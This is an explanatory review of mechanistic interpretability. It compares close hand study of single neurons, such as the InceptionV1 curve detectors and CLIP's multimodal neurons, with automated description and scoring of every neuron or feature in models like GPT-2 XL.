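# Scaling automated interpretability: close study of single neurons and automatic descriptions of whole models

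## What is being described, and how much of it there is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Developers design the training process and the network's general layout, but they do not write the rules the network ends up following, and nobody can simply read those rules off the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those rules by examining the network's internal parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, divides the job into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions.

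Researchers describe the parts of a network in two ways. Some study a few parts closely by hand, often with experiments that switch a part off or force it on. Others have a second AI model write a short description of every part, with little or no human attention to any single one. Close study gives stronger evidence than automatic description, but covers only a tiny fraction of the model. How much this tradeoff matters depends on what the parts are and how many a modern model contains.

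### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer works on tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of a word, and in a vision transformer it is a small square patch of an image. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

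Two kinds of component add to it. The first, attention heads, move information between tokens. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026) gives the standard account, in which a head computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the preceding tokens and outputs a mixture of their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head could carry the information that "keys" is plural to the place where the model predicts the verb.

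The other components are the MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron), which process each token separately. *QuLoC* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, gives the formula for Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

MLP(x) = D [ SiLU(G x) ⊙ (U x) ]

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and G, U and D are matrices of weights. G and U each turn x into a longer list of numbers. SiLU is a non-linear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the 27-billion-parameter version, x has 5,120 entries and the list inside the brackets has 17,408.

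Each of those 17,408 entries is a neuron, and its value for a given token is its activation. The matrix D then holds one fixed vector for each neuron, and the output of the layer is simply

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

where a₁ is the activation of neuron 1 and d₁ is its vector. A neuron therefore has two sides that a description might cover: the inputs that make it active, and the effect of the vector it adds. In layers of this type an activation can also be strongly negative, and the neuron then adds its vector with the sign reversed. Older models such as GPT-2 use a plainer layer without the second factor, U x, but the sum at the end has the same form.

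Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector, the contributions of all the heads and neurons, and some constant terms. A language model multiplies this final vector by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding the results, so a researcher can work out how much a single head or neuron raised or lowered the score of "Rome". The model rescales the final vector before multiplying it by the matrix, so the researcher has to hold that scale fixed.

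This quantity is the component's direct effect. It leaves out any effect the component has by changing the input of later layers, which may be nearly all the effect of a neuron in an early layer. Sharkey and colleagues explain that to measure this indirect effect, researchers have to intervene by replacing the component's activation during a run of the model, then record what changes downstream.

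### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* cites a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons are therefore often poor units to describe, although they look like the natural choice and computer vision researchers treated them that way for some years. Attention heads have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and whole layers are too coarse to be useful units.

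This led researchers to look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one concept. The direction may combine many neurons or coincide with a single one. Researchers have not agreed on a more formal definition. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so unrelated features have to share neurons.

A toy case shows how the sharing can work. Let two neurons, A and B, carry three features:

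| Feature present | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| piano | 0 | 1 |
| rain | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neuron A is active for dogs and for rain, so it looks polysemantic when studied alone. Neurons A and B together identify the feature, as long as only one is present. A later layer can test for rain by computing 0.7A + 0.7B, which is about 1 for rain and only 0.7 for a dog or a piano, and applying a threshold between those values. The test fails when a dog and a piano appear together, each at strength 0.7, because the activations are then 0.7 and 0.7, exactly as for rain. Superposition causes little confusion only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and two seldom appear together.

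Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one possible explanation of it. A network with two neurons and two features might store the sum of the features in one neuron and their difference in the other. Both neurons would then look polysemantic, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the researcher has no word for. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that researchers had mistaken such neurons for arbitrary packings of features, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

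The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂, f₃, …, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, where the vectors v form a dictionary with one entry for each feature. Training commonly minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. For the toy network, a good dictionary would contain the three rows of the table. Given the activations 0.7 and 0.7, the SAE would assign rain a strength of 1, because the alternative, dog and piano at 0.7 each, has strengths that sum to 1.4 and so a larger penalty. This is usually right, but it is wrong when there is a dog beside a piano, and the mistake can't be detected from the activations.

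SAEs also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a dictionary with 16 million features, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The features found also depend on the training text. SAEs trained on chats had a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked. It is not settled whether training an SAE is necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

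### CLIP, a model with pictures and words in one space

Much of the work on automatic description began with CLIP, a model that suits it unusually well. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear projection, a matrix that maps its output into a common vector space. Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how far two vectors point the same way) between each image and its own text, and lowered it for the billion or so wrong pairings. The vectors for a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" therefore end up pointing in similar directions.

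In versions of CLIP with a transformer image encoder, the encoder's output is a sum of contributions from its components, and the projection maps each contribution separately into the same space as the text embeddings. A researcher can therefore label a component by finding the texts closest to its contribution, without using another model to write a description.

That convenience is partly luck. Other systems of the time used a non-linear projection here, which would have mixed the contributions together. Radford and colleagues chose a linear one after noticing no difference in training efficiency between the two, and did not give interpretability as a reason. A vision transformer trained only on images, or on a fixed list of categories, has no text encoder, so its contributions can't be compared with texts in this way. A language model is in between, because its last matrix converts each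 contribution into scores for single vocabulary tokens, but not for phrases or sentences.

### How many units there are

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and in 2023 OpenAI published an automatic description of every one. Current models are larger. In a model that uses every neuron on every token, the number of neurons is the number of layers times the width of each MLP layer. A configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for a model with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, lists 64 layers, an MLP width of 25,600 and 64 attention heads per layer, which gives 1,638,400 neurons and 4,096 heads. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) count neurons the same way in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. By this method, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.3 million.

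Mixture-of-experts models complicate the neuron count because they divide each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, each 768 neurons wide, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). That makes 4.7 million neurons in total, but each token uses only 8 experts per layer, which is fewer than 300,000 neurons across all layers.

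| Model | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 6,400 | 307,200 neurons |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 × 17,408 | 1,114,112 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 × 25,600 | 1,638,400 neurons |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 × 28,672 | 2,293,760 neurons |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 × 128 × 768 | 4,718,592 neurons |
| SAE for GPT-4 | chosen by the researchers | 16 million features |

The largest open-weight models have many more neurons than the models in this table. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running language models, describes Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B as having 92 layers and 512 experts. If every layer has 512 experts, and each expert has as many neurons as one in the 30-billion-parameter model, the larger model has about 36 million neurons in its experts.

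The last row of the table counts features rather than neurons. A model has a fixed number of neurons, but the number of features is a setting of the SAE, and researchers who want more can train a bigger dictionary. "All the features" of a model therefore has no definite meaning.

At one hour per neuron and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 154 years to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL and about 819 years for Qwen3-32B. An hour is not much time for one neuron, because it has an activation for every token. A million tokens of text produce a million activations per neuron to account for.

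### Two questions and three claims

Coverage is the share of a model's units about which a study reports something. A careful study of ten neurons in Qwen3-32B, which has 1.6 million, has a coverage of 0.0006%. One question is what researchers can learn about the rest of the model from such a study, compared with a shallow description of every neuron. Another is whether the methods that work on CLIP also work on models that lack its shared space of images and texts. The answers depend on what a researcher means by having described a model, which could be any of three claims that people tend to confuse.

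In the weakest sense of coverage, a unit is covered if it has a description. Coverage in this sense can reach 100% immediately, because an explainer model will produce a fluent sentence about any unit it is given. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the most common method, looking for what a unit's most activating examples have in common, often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions. OpenAI described every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but the vast majority of the descriptions were poor by its own scoring.

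Saying that the description is correct is a stronger claim. A correct description lets someone predict the unit's activations on text that wasn't used to write it. A description can fit one dataset and fail on another. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from. A description can also be correct about a unit's inputs without covering its effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help count sentences, and even a perfect prediction of its activations would not show which.

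The most important claim for safety is that the descriptions together explain the model. Even if every neuron's description were correct, the result would be a list of 1.6 million separate texts, and the model's behaviour depends on how the neurons combine. Sharkey and colleagues take understanding a network to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it. They add that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in the few fair comparisons with other methods on realistic tasks. If nine in ten descriptions were right, about 164,000 neurons in Qwen3-32B would still have wrong ones, and the overall accuracy rate does not show how much the model relies on those neurons.

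Researchers can also learn about a whole model without describing what any of its units responds to. Han and colleagues took 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and estimated how much every neuron in six language models contributed to each. They then disrupted the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, which in Llama-3.1-70B would be about 2,300. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. This is causal evidence about how large models divide tasks among their neurons.

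## What close study of single neurons can establish

In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI spent months trying to prove that ten neurons in an image model detect curves. The model is old and small by current standards, and most researchers no longer work this way. The studies still matter because they set out the evidence needed to claim to know what a neuron does, and automatic descriptions can be held to the same standard.

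The model, InceptionV1, is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. Each layer applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the image. A neuron here is one channel of a layer, and it has one activation per position, much as a transformer's neuron has one per token. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, and a function called ReLU then sets negative results to zero.

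Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, picked curves because they lie between two kinds of feature. Researchers agreed that networks detect edges, but many doubted that single neurons detect heads or cars. The ten neurons are in a layer called 3b, and each seemed to respond to curves at its own orientation. Saying that they "detect curves" could mean four separate things:

- Curves cause the activation, and not something else that tends to appear alongside curves.
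- The neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- They respond to nothing else of importance.
- Together they cover every orientation.

### What makes a curve detector active

Feature visualization tests whether curves themselves cause these neurons to activate. A program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise one neuron's activation, and for these neurons the result was always a curve. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method rules out a neuron that responds only to something that often appears with curves. Cammarata and colleagues also rewarded the program for producing different kinds of image and still got curves, so the neurons are unlikely to respond equally strongly to something else. But the method only looks for images that activate a neuron strongly, so it would miss something quite different that the neuron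 might respond to weakly.

For the rest of the range, the researchers used photographs from ImageNet, on which InceptionV1 was trained. They focused on neuron 379, which is active in about 11% of cases. The photographs with the highest activations contained clear curves at the expected orientation. At low activations the curves were too flat or slightly rotated, and around zero there were mostly straight lines or no arcs. The most negative pre-ReLU values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

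Neuron 379 responded to curves, including in photographs of clocks. The researchers found this by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight to the neuron, then visualizing the result to see which part of a photograph was responsible. Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector.

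Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The sample had equal numbers from each activation level. The labels separated well by activation, although some images labeled unrelated turned out to contain faint curves.

This is good evidence that a strong activation means a curve. It is weaker evidence that a curve produces a strong activation, because strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves fall where the neuron is barely active or inactive. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors. They also argued that counting images is the wrong measure, and weighted each image by its activation instead. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 90 images and of 30 on 10 images. The strong cases are 10% of the images, but they supply 300 of the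 total activation of 390, or 77%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of neuron 379's output. The researchers attributed the remaining 45% to mislabelled images and noise. Their other experiments make that plausible, but the labels alone don't rule out a secondary function.

Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so the group drew its own curves, varying orientation and radius separately, and recorded the activation for each drawing. These simple drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the claim that the neurons respond to curves in general. The group also drew angles to test whether the neurons responded to any shape with a line in the right direction. An angle produced some activation when one of its sides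 lined up with the preferred curve, and the activation grew as the corner was rounded. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the description "responds to curves at this orientation" is right in general but can be badly off for a particular image.

To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the researchers rotated photographs and plotted each neuron's activation against the angle, a plot neuroscientists call a tuning curve. As one neuron's activation fell, a neighbour's rose. The researchers thought that neurons responding to two orientations at once helped to fill the gaps between some neighbours. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find curve features at orientations the known neurons did not cover. Months of work on the ten neurons had not found these features, because a study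 of neurons can't easily find a feature that has no neuron of its own.

### Reading the weights and writing new ones

All of these experiments depend on the images someone thought to try, whereas the weights determine the neuron's activation on every possible image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how to read the weights. The layer before 3b contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of these to each detector in 3b. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The neuron in 3b adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along this arc. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they reduce the activation. For a 3b detector with another orientation, the whole pattern is rotated.

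If a curve detector also responded to fur, it should have large weights from neurons that respond to fur. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of such a second cause, but they found many small weights whose role they could not explain. Their grids also merge two steps of the computation and ignore a ReLU between them. Reading weights also requires knowing what the neurons at both ends do. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

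The weights leading out of the curve detectors help show what the rest of the network uses the detectors for, which we can't learn from activations. The detectors feed neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces in the next layer, as one would expect.

The most demanding test was to rebuild the neurons from the explanation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand and compared its curve neurons with the originals on drawn curves. The two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. Olah says in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers.

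If the explanation had left out an essential step, the network built from it would have failed, so the test rules out an explanation that only sounds complete. However, the hand-written neurons handled colour and texture less well than the trained ones, and a working copy does not prove that the unexplained small weights in the original do nothing.

Researchers can also test an explanation by removing part of the network. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for animal heads facing left and right. According to Olah, when the group removed the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, the model misclassified animals facing right. Unlike the experiments on activations, this result connects a neuron's description to the model's final answers.

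### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The same group then applied its methods to a much larger set of neurons, with less evidence for each. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. They worked mainly on the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons in their main model. For each neuron, they looked at feature visualizations and at the photographs and images of printed English words that activated it most.

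Many neurons responded to a subject in several forms. One was active for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the printed word "spider". The researchers sorted some of these neurons by hand into families, including regions, people, emotions, religions, art styles, brands and holidays. They chose the labels after looking at hundreds of images per neuron.

OpenAI's own summary called the majority of the model's neurons "readily interpretable", but the count in the article covers only 50 neurons from one layer. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of these interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, though each of their meanings made sense, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%. "Interpretable" here means that a person recognised a theme in the evidence. A neuron could be counted as interpretable without anyone drawing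 test images for it, reading its weights or checking its label against new photographs.

The themes were also loose. The Donald Trump neuron was also active for Mike Pence, but less strongly. Goh and colleagues estimated the share of region neurons at about 4% under a strict definition and as much as 8% under a broad one.

The team studied a few neurons more closely. For the Trump neuron, they labelled about 650 images from across its range of activations, and more than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. They also labelled over 400 images for a neuron that responded most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. The images at medium activations, which are far more common, mostly shared the ethnicity of the people in them. A description based only on the top images would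 have left out most of what this neuron responds to, including the part most relevant to bias.

Hand labels have weaknesses, but some led to correct predictions about faults in the model. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and printed dollar signs, which suggested that dollar signs might make CLIP mistake other objects for piggy banks. Goh and colleagues added dollar signs to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the output of a classifier built on CLIP changed to "piggy bank" for 36.4% of them. Adding the word "trash", which they had found in the same way, changed the output to "waste container" for 95.4%.

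But even a perfect catalogue of neurons would have missed some of what the model can do. OpenAI's staff noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron, or a simple combination such as "California" plus "city", and found neither. Researchers have since replaced hand sorting with automatic labels for CLIP's transformer version, as in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*.

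### How top examples mislead

The clocks and the Ghana neuron suggest that a neuron's top examples can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues measured how often this happens in Google's BERT. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence, and they call each of the 768 positions a neuron. These are not MLP neurons, which affects how far the result applies to MLP neurons.

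The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between collections of text. On Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have reached a clear and confident description of the neuron, but a different collection would have led to a different description.

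To see whether this was typical, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. Two people annotated each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
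|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real, since random sentences seldom had one. But they changed from one collection to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions did as well as neurons at producing patterns, so a pattern in a neuron's top examples is not evidence that the model uses that neuron for that concept.

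Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors and so form clusters. The sentences furthest in any direction often belong to the same cluster, so they resemble each other whatever the direction stands for. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest cluster differs between them. Unusual sentences made the illusion worse on Quora, where the 1% furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top examples, but it persisted without them. Annotators also contributed, with the most cautious finding 0.56 patterns per direction and the most generous 1.6.

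Some of BERT's directions do track something general, but a list of ten top sentences is a poor way to discover what. The team also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It held in all four collections for only 1.9%, which is still far more than chance would produce.

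The result probably applies less strongly to MLP neurons. A non-linear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align concepts with single neurons. No such function acts on the individual entries of BERT's sentence vector. Goh and colleagues had the impression that CLIP's neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, although they did not report a blind comparison like the one for BERT. The result is also less of a concern for the curve detector study, because that study used the full range of activations, images from outside the dataset, and the weights.

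### Which neurons get studied, and at what cost

A more basic objection to close study is that the chosen neurons may not be typical. Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that curves suited them because they are easy to draw and because the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. Success with such neurons is little evidence about the average one. Olah said in his talk that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons and that the group understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. Coverage of the later layers must therefore have been much lower. The ten curve detectors make up 0.1% of the model. The other neurons include some like the one that responds to cats and cars, and researchers were again debating the meaning of such neurons in 2026.

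The group had some success even with neurons that were hard to interpret at first. One puzzling family turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that these neurons are also active where the texture changes without any edge, so "edge detector" would be the wrong label. A neuron that looks confusing may just respond to something unfamiliar, but two well-studied families are too few to tell us how often this happens.

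Close study also takes a lot of labour. The estimate of 154 years for GPT-2 XL was based on one hour per neuron, far less than the curve detectors took. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detector family but spent months. If we assume the ten neurons took 500 hours, about three months of work for one person, each took 50 hours. At this rate, InceptionV1 would take 250 person-years and GPT-2 XL would take 7,680.

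Families reduce the work somewhat, because a researcher who understands one curve detector largely understands its rotated copies. The researchers who studied the curve detectors also say they understood the basics at first glance, and that visualizations and top photographs usually reveal a family's main function within seconds. On this view, the months of work mostly confirmed what they already believed. If first impressions are usually right, a program that produces similar descriptions for every neuron would be very useful, although the BERT study shows why someone would have to check them.

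### The case for depth

Olah and colleagues argue for studying a few neurons closely because claims about them can be proved wrong. Someone who understands a small group of neurons should be able to predict what happens when the weights are changed, and anyone can test that prediction by making the change. Claims about a whole network are much harder to test. Olah and colleagues accept that each result covers very little, and hope that enough small results could eventually add up to an account of the model. Such an account was still a long way off in 2020, when Olah said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network.

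A single well-proved case is stronger evidence when the question is whether something exists at all. Many researchers at the time doubted that neurons track anything a person could name, and suspected that apparent examples were responses to texture or other correlated patterns. Ten neurons are enough to refute the strong form of that view, even if they were picked for their clarity. The findings may also apply to other models. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, though they called this evidence anecdotal and had not shown that the weights matched.

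Close studies of single neurons also provide a standard for judging automatic methods. Researchers know that a correct description of a curve detector has to include its preferred orientation, its weaker response to imperfect curves, its negative values for opposing curves, and how later layers use its output. An explainer model that saw only the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379 might well write "clocks". That description would fit most of the photographs but fail to predict the neuron's response to a plain drawing of an arc.

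## Describing every unit in a model automatically

Nobody can check descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL by hand, so a program that writes them also needs to measure how good each one is. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to make the predictions that tested them. Later surveys have mostly kept this design and replaced its expensive steps.

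### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The procedure uses a model in each of three roles. The subject is the model whose neurons need descriptions, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes a description of a neuron, and the simulator uses that description to predict the neuron's activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise how the roles fit together:

1. The researchers run tens of thousands of short excerpts through the subject, record each neuron's activation on every token, and keep the excerpts where it is highest.
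2. The explainer receives some of these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
3. The simulator receives the description and other excerpts without their activations, and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation score.

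The prediction for a token is an average. If the simulator gives a probability of one half to 8 and one half to 10, the predicted activation is 9. The score is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between the real and simulated activations, and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that always predicted half the real value would still score 1.

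*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron for due dates and the text "Submissions are due September 1st", which Llama's tokenizer splits into eight tokens. The activations below are invented, and the last column shows what a simulator might predict from a vaguer description.

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "deadlines for submissions" | Simulated from "dates" |
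|---|---|---|---|
| Sub | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| missions | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| are | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| due | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| September | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| (space) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| st | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Every column has an average of 3. For the first description, the products of the deviations sum to 60, and the squared deviations sum to 64 and 72, so the score is 60 / √(64 × 72), or 0.88. For "dates", the products sum to 28, and the score is 0.41. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance the predictions account for, which is 78% for the first description and 17% for the second.

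The score depends heavily on the choice of test excerpts. A neuron is inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. A sample of only top excerpts can't show whether the description also fits text on which the neuron is inactive. Bills and colleagues therefore reported scores on a mixture of the two. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that each score is based on ten excerpts, five from the top and five chosen at random. It also found many errors in the best-scoring descriptions.

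Suppose the test of the invented neuron also includes eight tokens of unrelated random text, where the real and predicted values are all zero. The score for "dates" rises from 0.41 to 0.62, because the simulator gets credit for predicting that the neuron is inactive. Now suppose the eight tokens are "She was born on 4 May 1990." The neuron is still inactive, but from "dates" the simulator predicts 5, 9 and 5 for the day, month and year, and the score falls to 0.28. Random text exposes an overly broad description only if it happens to contain something that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron, and five short excerpts seldom will.

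Bills and colleagues also defined a stricter test, which measures whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones inside the subject:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in GPT-2 XL's output probabilities when the simulated activations replace the real ones. D(mean) is the average change when the neuron's mean activation replaces them, which is called mean-ablation. If mean-ablation changes the output by 0.04 and the simulated activations change it by 0.01, the score is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. This test requires extra runs of GPT-2 XL for every description, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was writing descriptions that only GPT-4 could use.

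### Results for GPT-2 XL

Choi and colleagues report that the average score was 0.151. A description with that score accounts for about 2% of the variance in its neuron's activations on the test excerpts. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, with a score of at least 0.8, but said most of these were not very interesting.

A larger group in the same study, about 5,200 neurons (1.7%), had descriptions that accounted for about half of the variance. The cut-off was therefore a correlation of about 0.7 rather than 0.5, since 0.7² is 0.49. The other published figures fit only this reading. Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 is higher than those of roughly 98.5% of the neurons, which leaves about 4,600 above it. If the cut-off were 0.5, only about 600 neurons would score between 0.5 and 0.718, while some 3,600 would score in the much narrower range from 0.718 to 0.8.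 That would be very odd for scores that average 0.15. The Hindustan Times sets this 1.7% beside a 2026 recount that found one main meaning in about 70% of sampled neurons, but the two figures measure different things, a problem thezvi warns about in similar comparisons in *I Can See Everything*.

Low scores could come from poor descriptions, from a poor simulator, or from neurons that no short description fits. GPT-4's descriptions were part of the problem. OpenAI's contractors wrote better ones, and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) notes that GPT-4 tended to use a general term where a more specific one would have fitted. But the contractors' descriptions also scored low, so a better writer would not have been enough. Scores rose slowly as the explainer model got larger. Larger simulators also did better, but still not as well as people doing the same task.

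The subject model had a larger effect on scores. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the subject model got larger. OpenAI suggested that larger models did worse because their later layers are harder to explain. Training subject models with a different activation function raised scores, as did having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to each description and revise it after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

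An experiment on layer 10 suggests that neurons are often the wrong unit. The researchers started from random directions in the layer's activation space. For each direction, GPT-4 wrote a description and simulated activations from it. The researchers then adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched the simulated ones more closely, and repeated the process. These directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, so the same explainer and simulator could produce high scores when given suitable units. However, the process selects directions because they match a description, and the model may not use them. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found clear patterns in random directions in BERT.

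OpenAI released the descriptions and scores, along with each neuron's activations at several levels and the neurons most strongly connected to it. According to an August 2023 correction in a copy of the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the team had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the models' activation function, which shifted the activations. The median error was 0.009 in the smaller of the two GPT-2 models for which the notes give figures.

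### Cheaper scores for millions of features

SAEs made it more important to reduce the compute used for scoring, because a single dictionary can have more features than the model has neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) looked for tests that take less compute than simulation. They reasoned that most of the variance in a sparse feature comes from whether it is active at all, so a description mainly needs to separate text that activates the feature from text that does not. A scorer model can then answer yes-or-no questions instead of predicting a number for every token.

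Their two main tests differ in what the scorer sees:

- In detection, the scorer reads the description and some whole excerpts, and picks out the excerpts that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt carry marks, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active.

One feature, for example, is active on words for returning or moving back, as in "were forced to retreat". In detection, the question is whether that excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is whether the right word is marked. A description can pass one test and fail the other. If a feature is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, the description "the word bank" would do well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token. It would do worse on detection if some of the inactive excerpts used "bank" in its financial sense.

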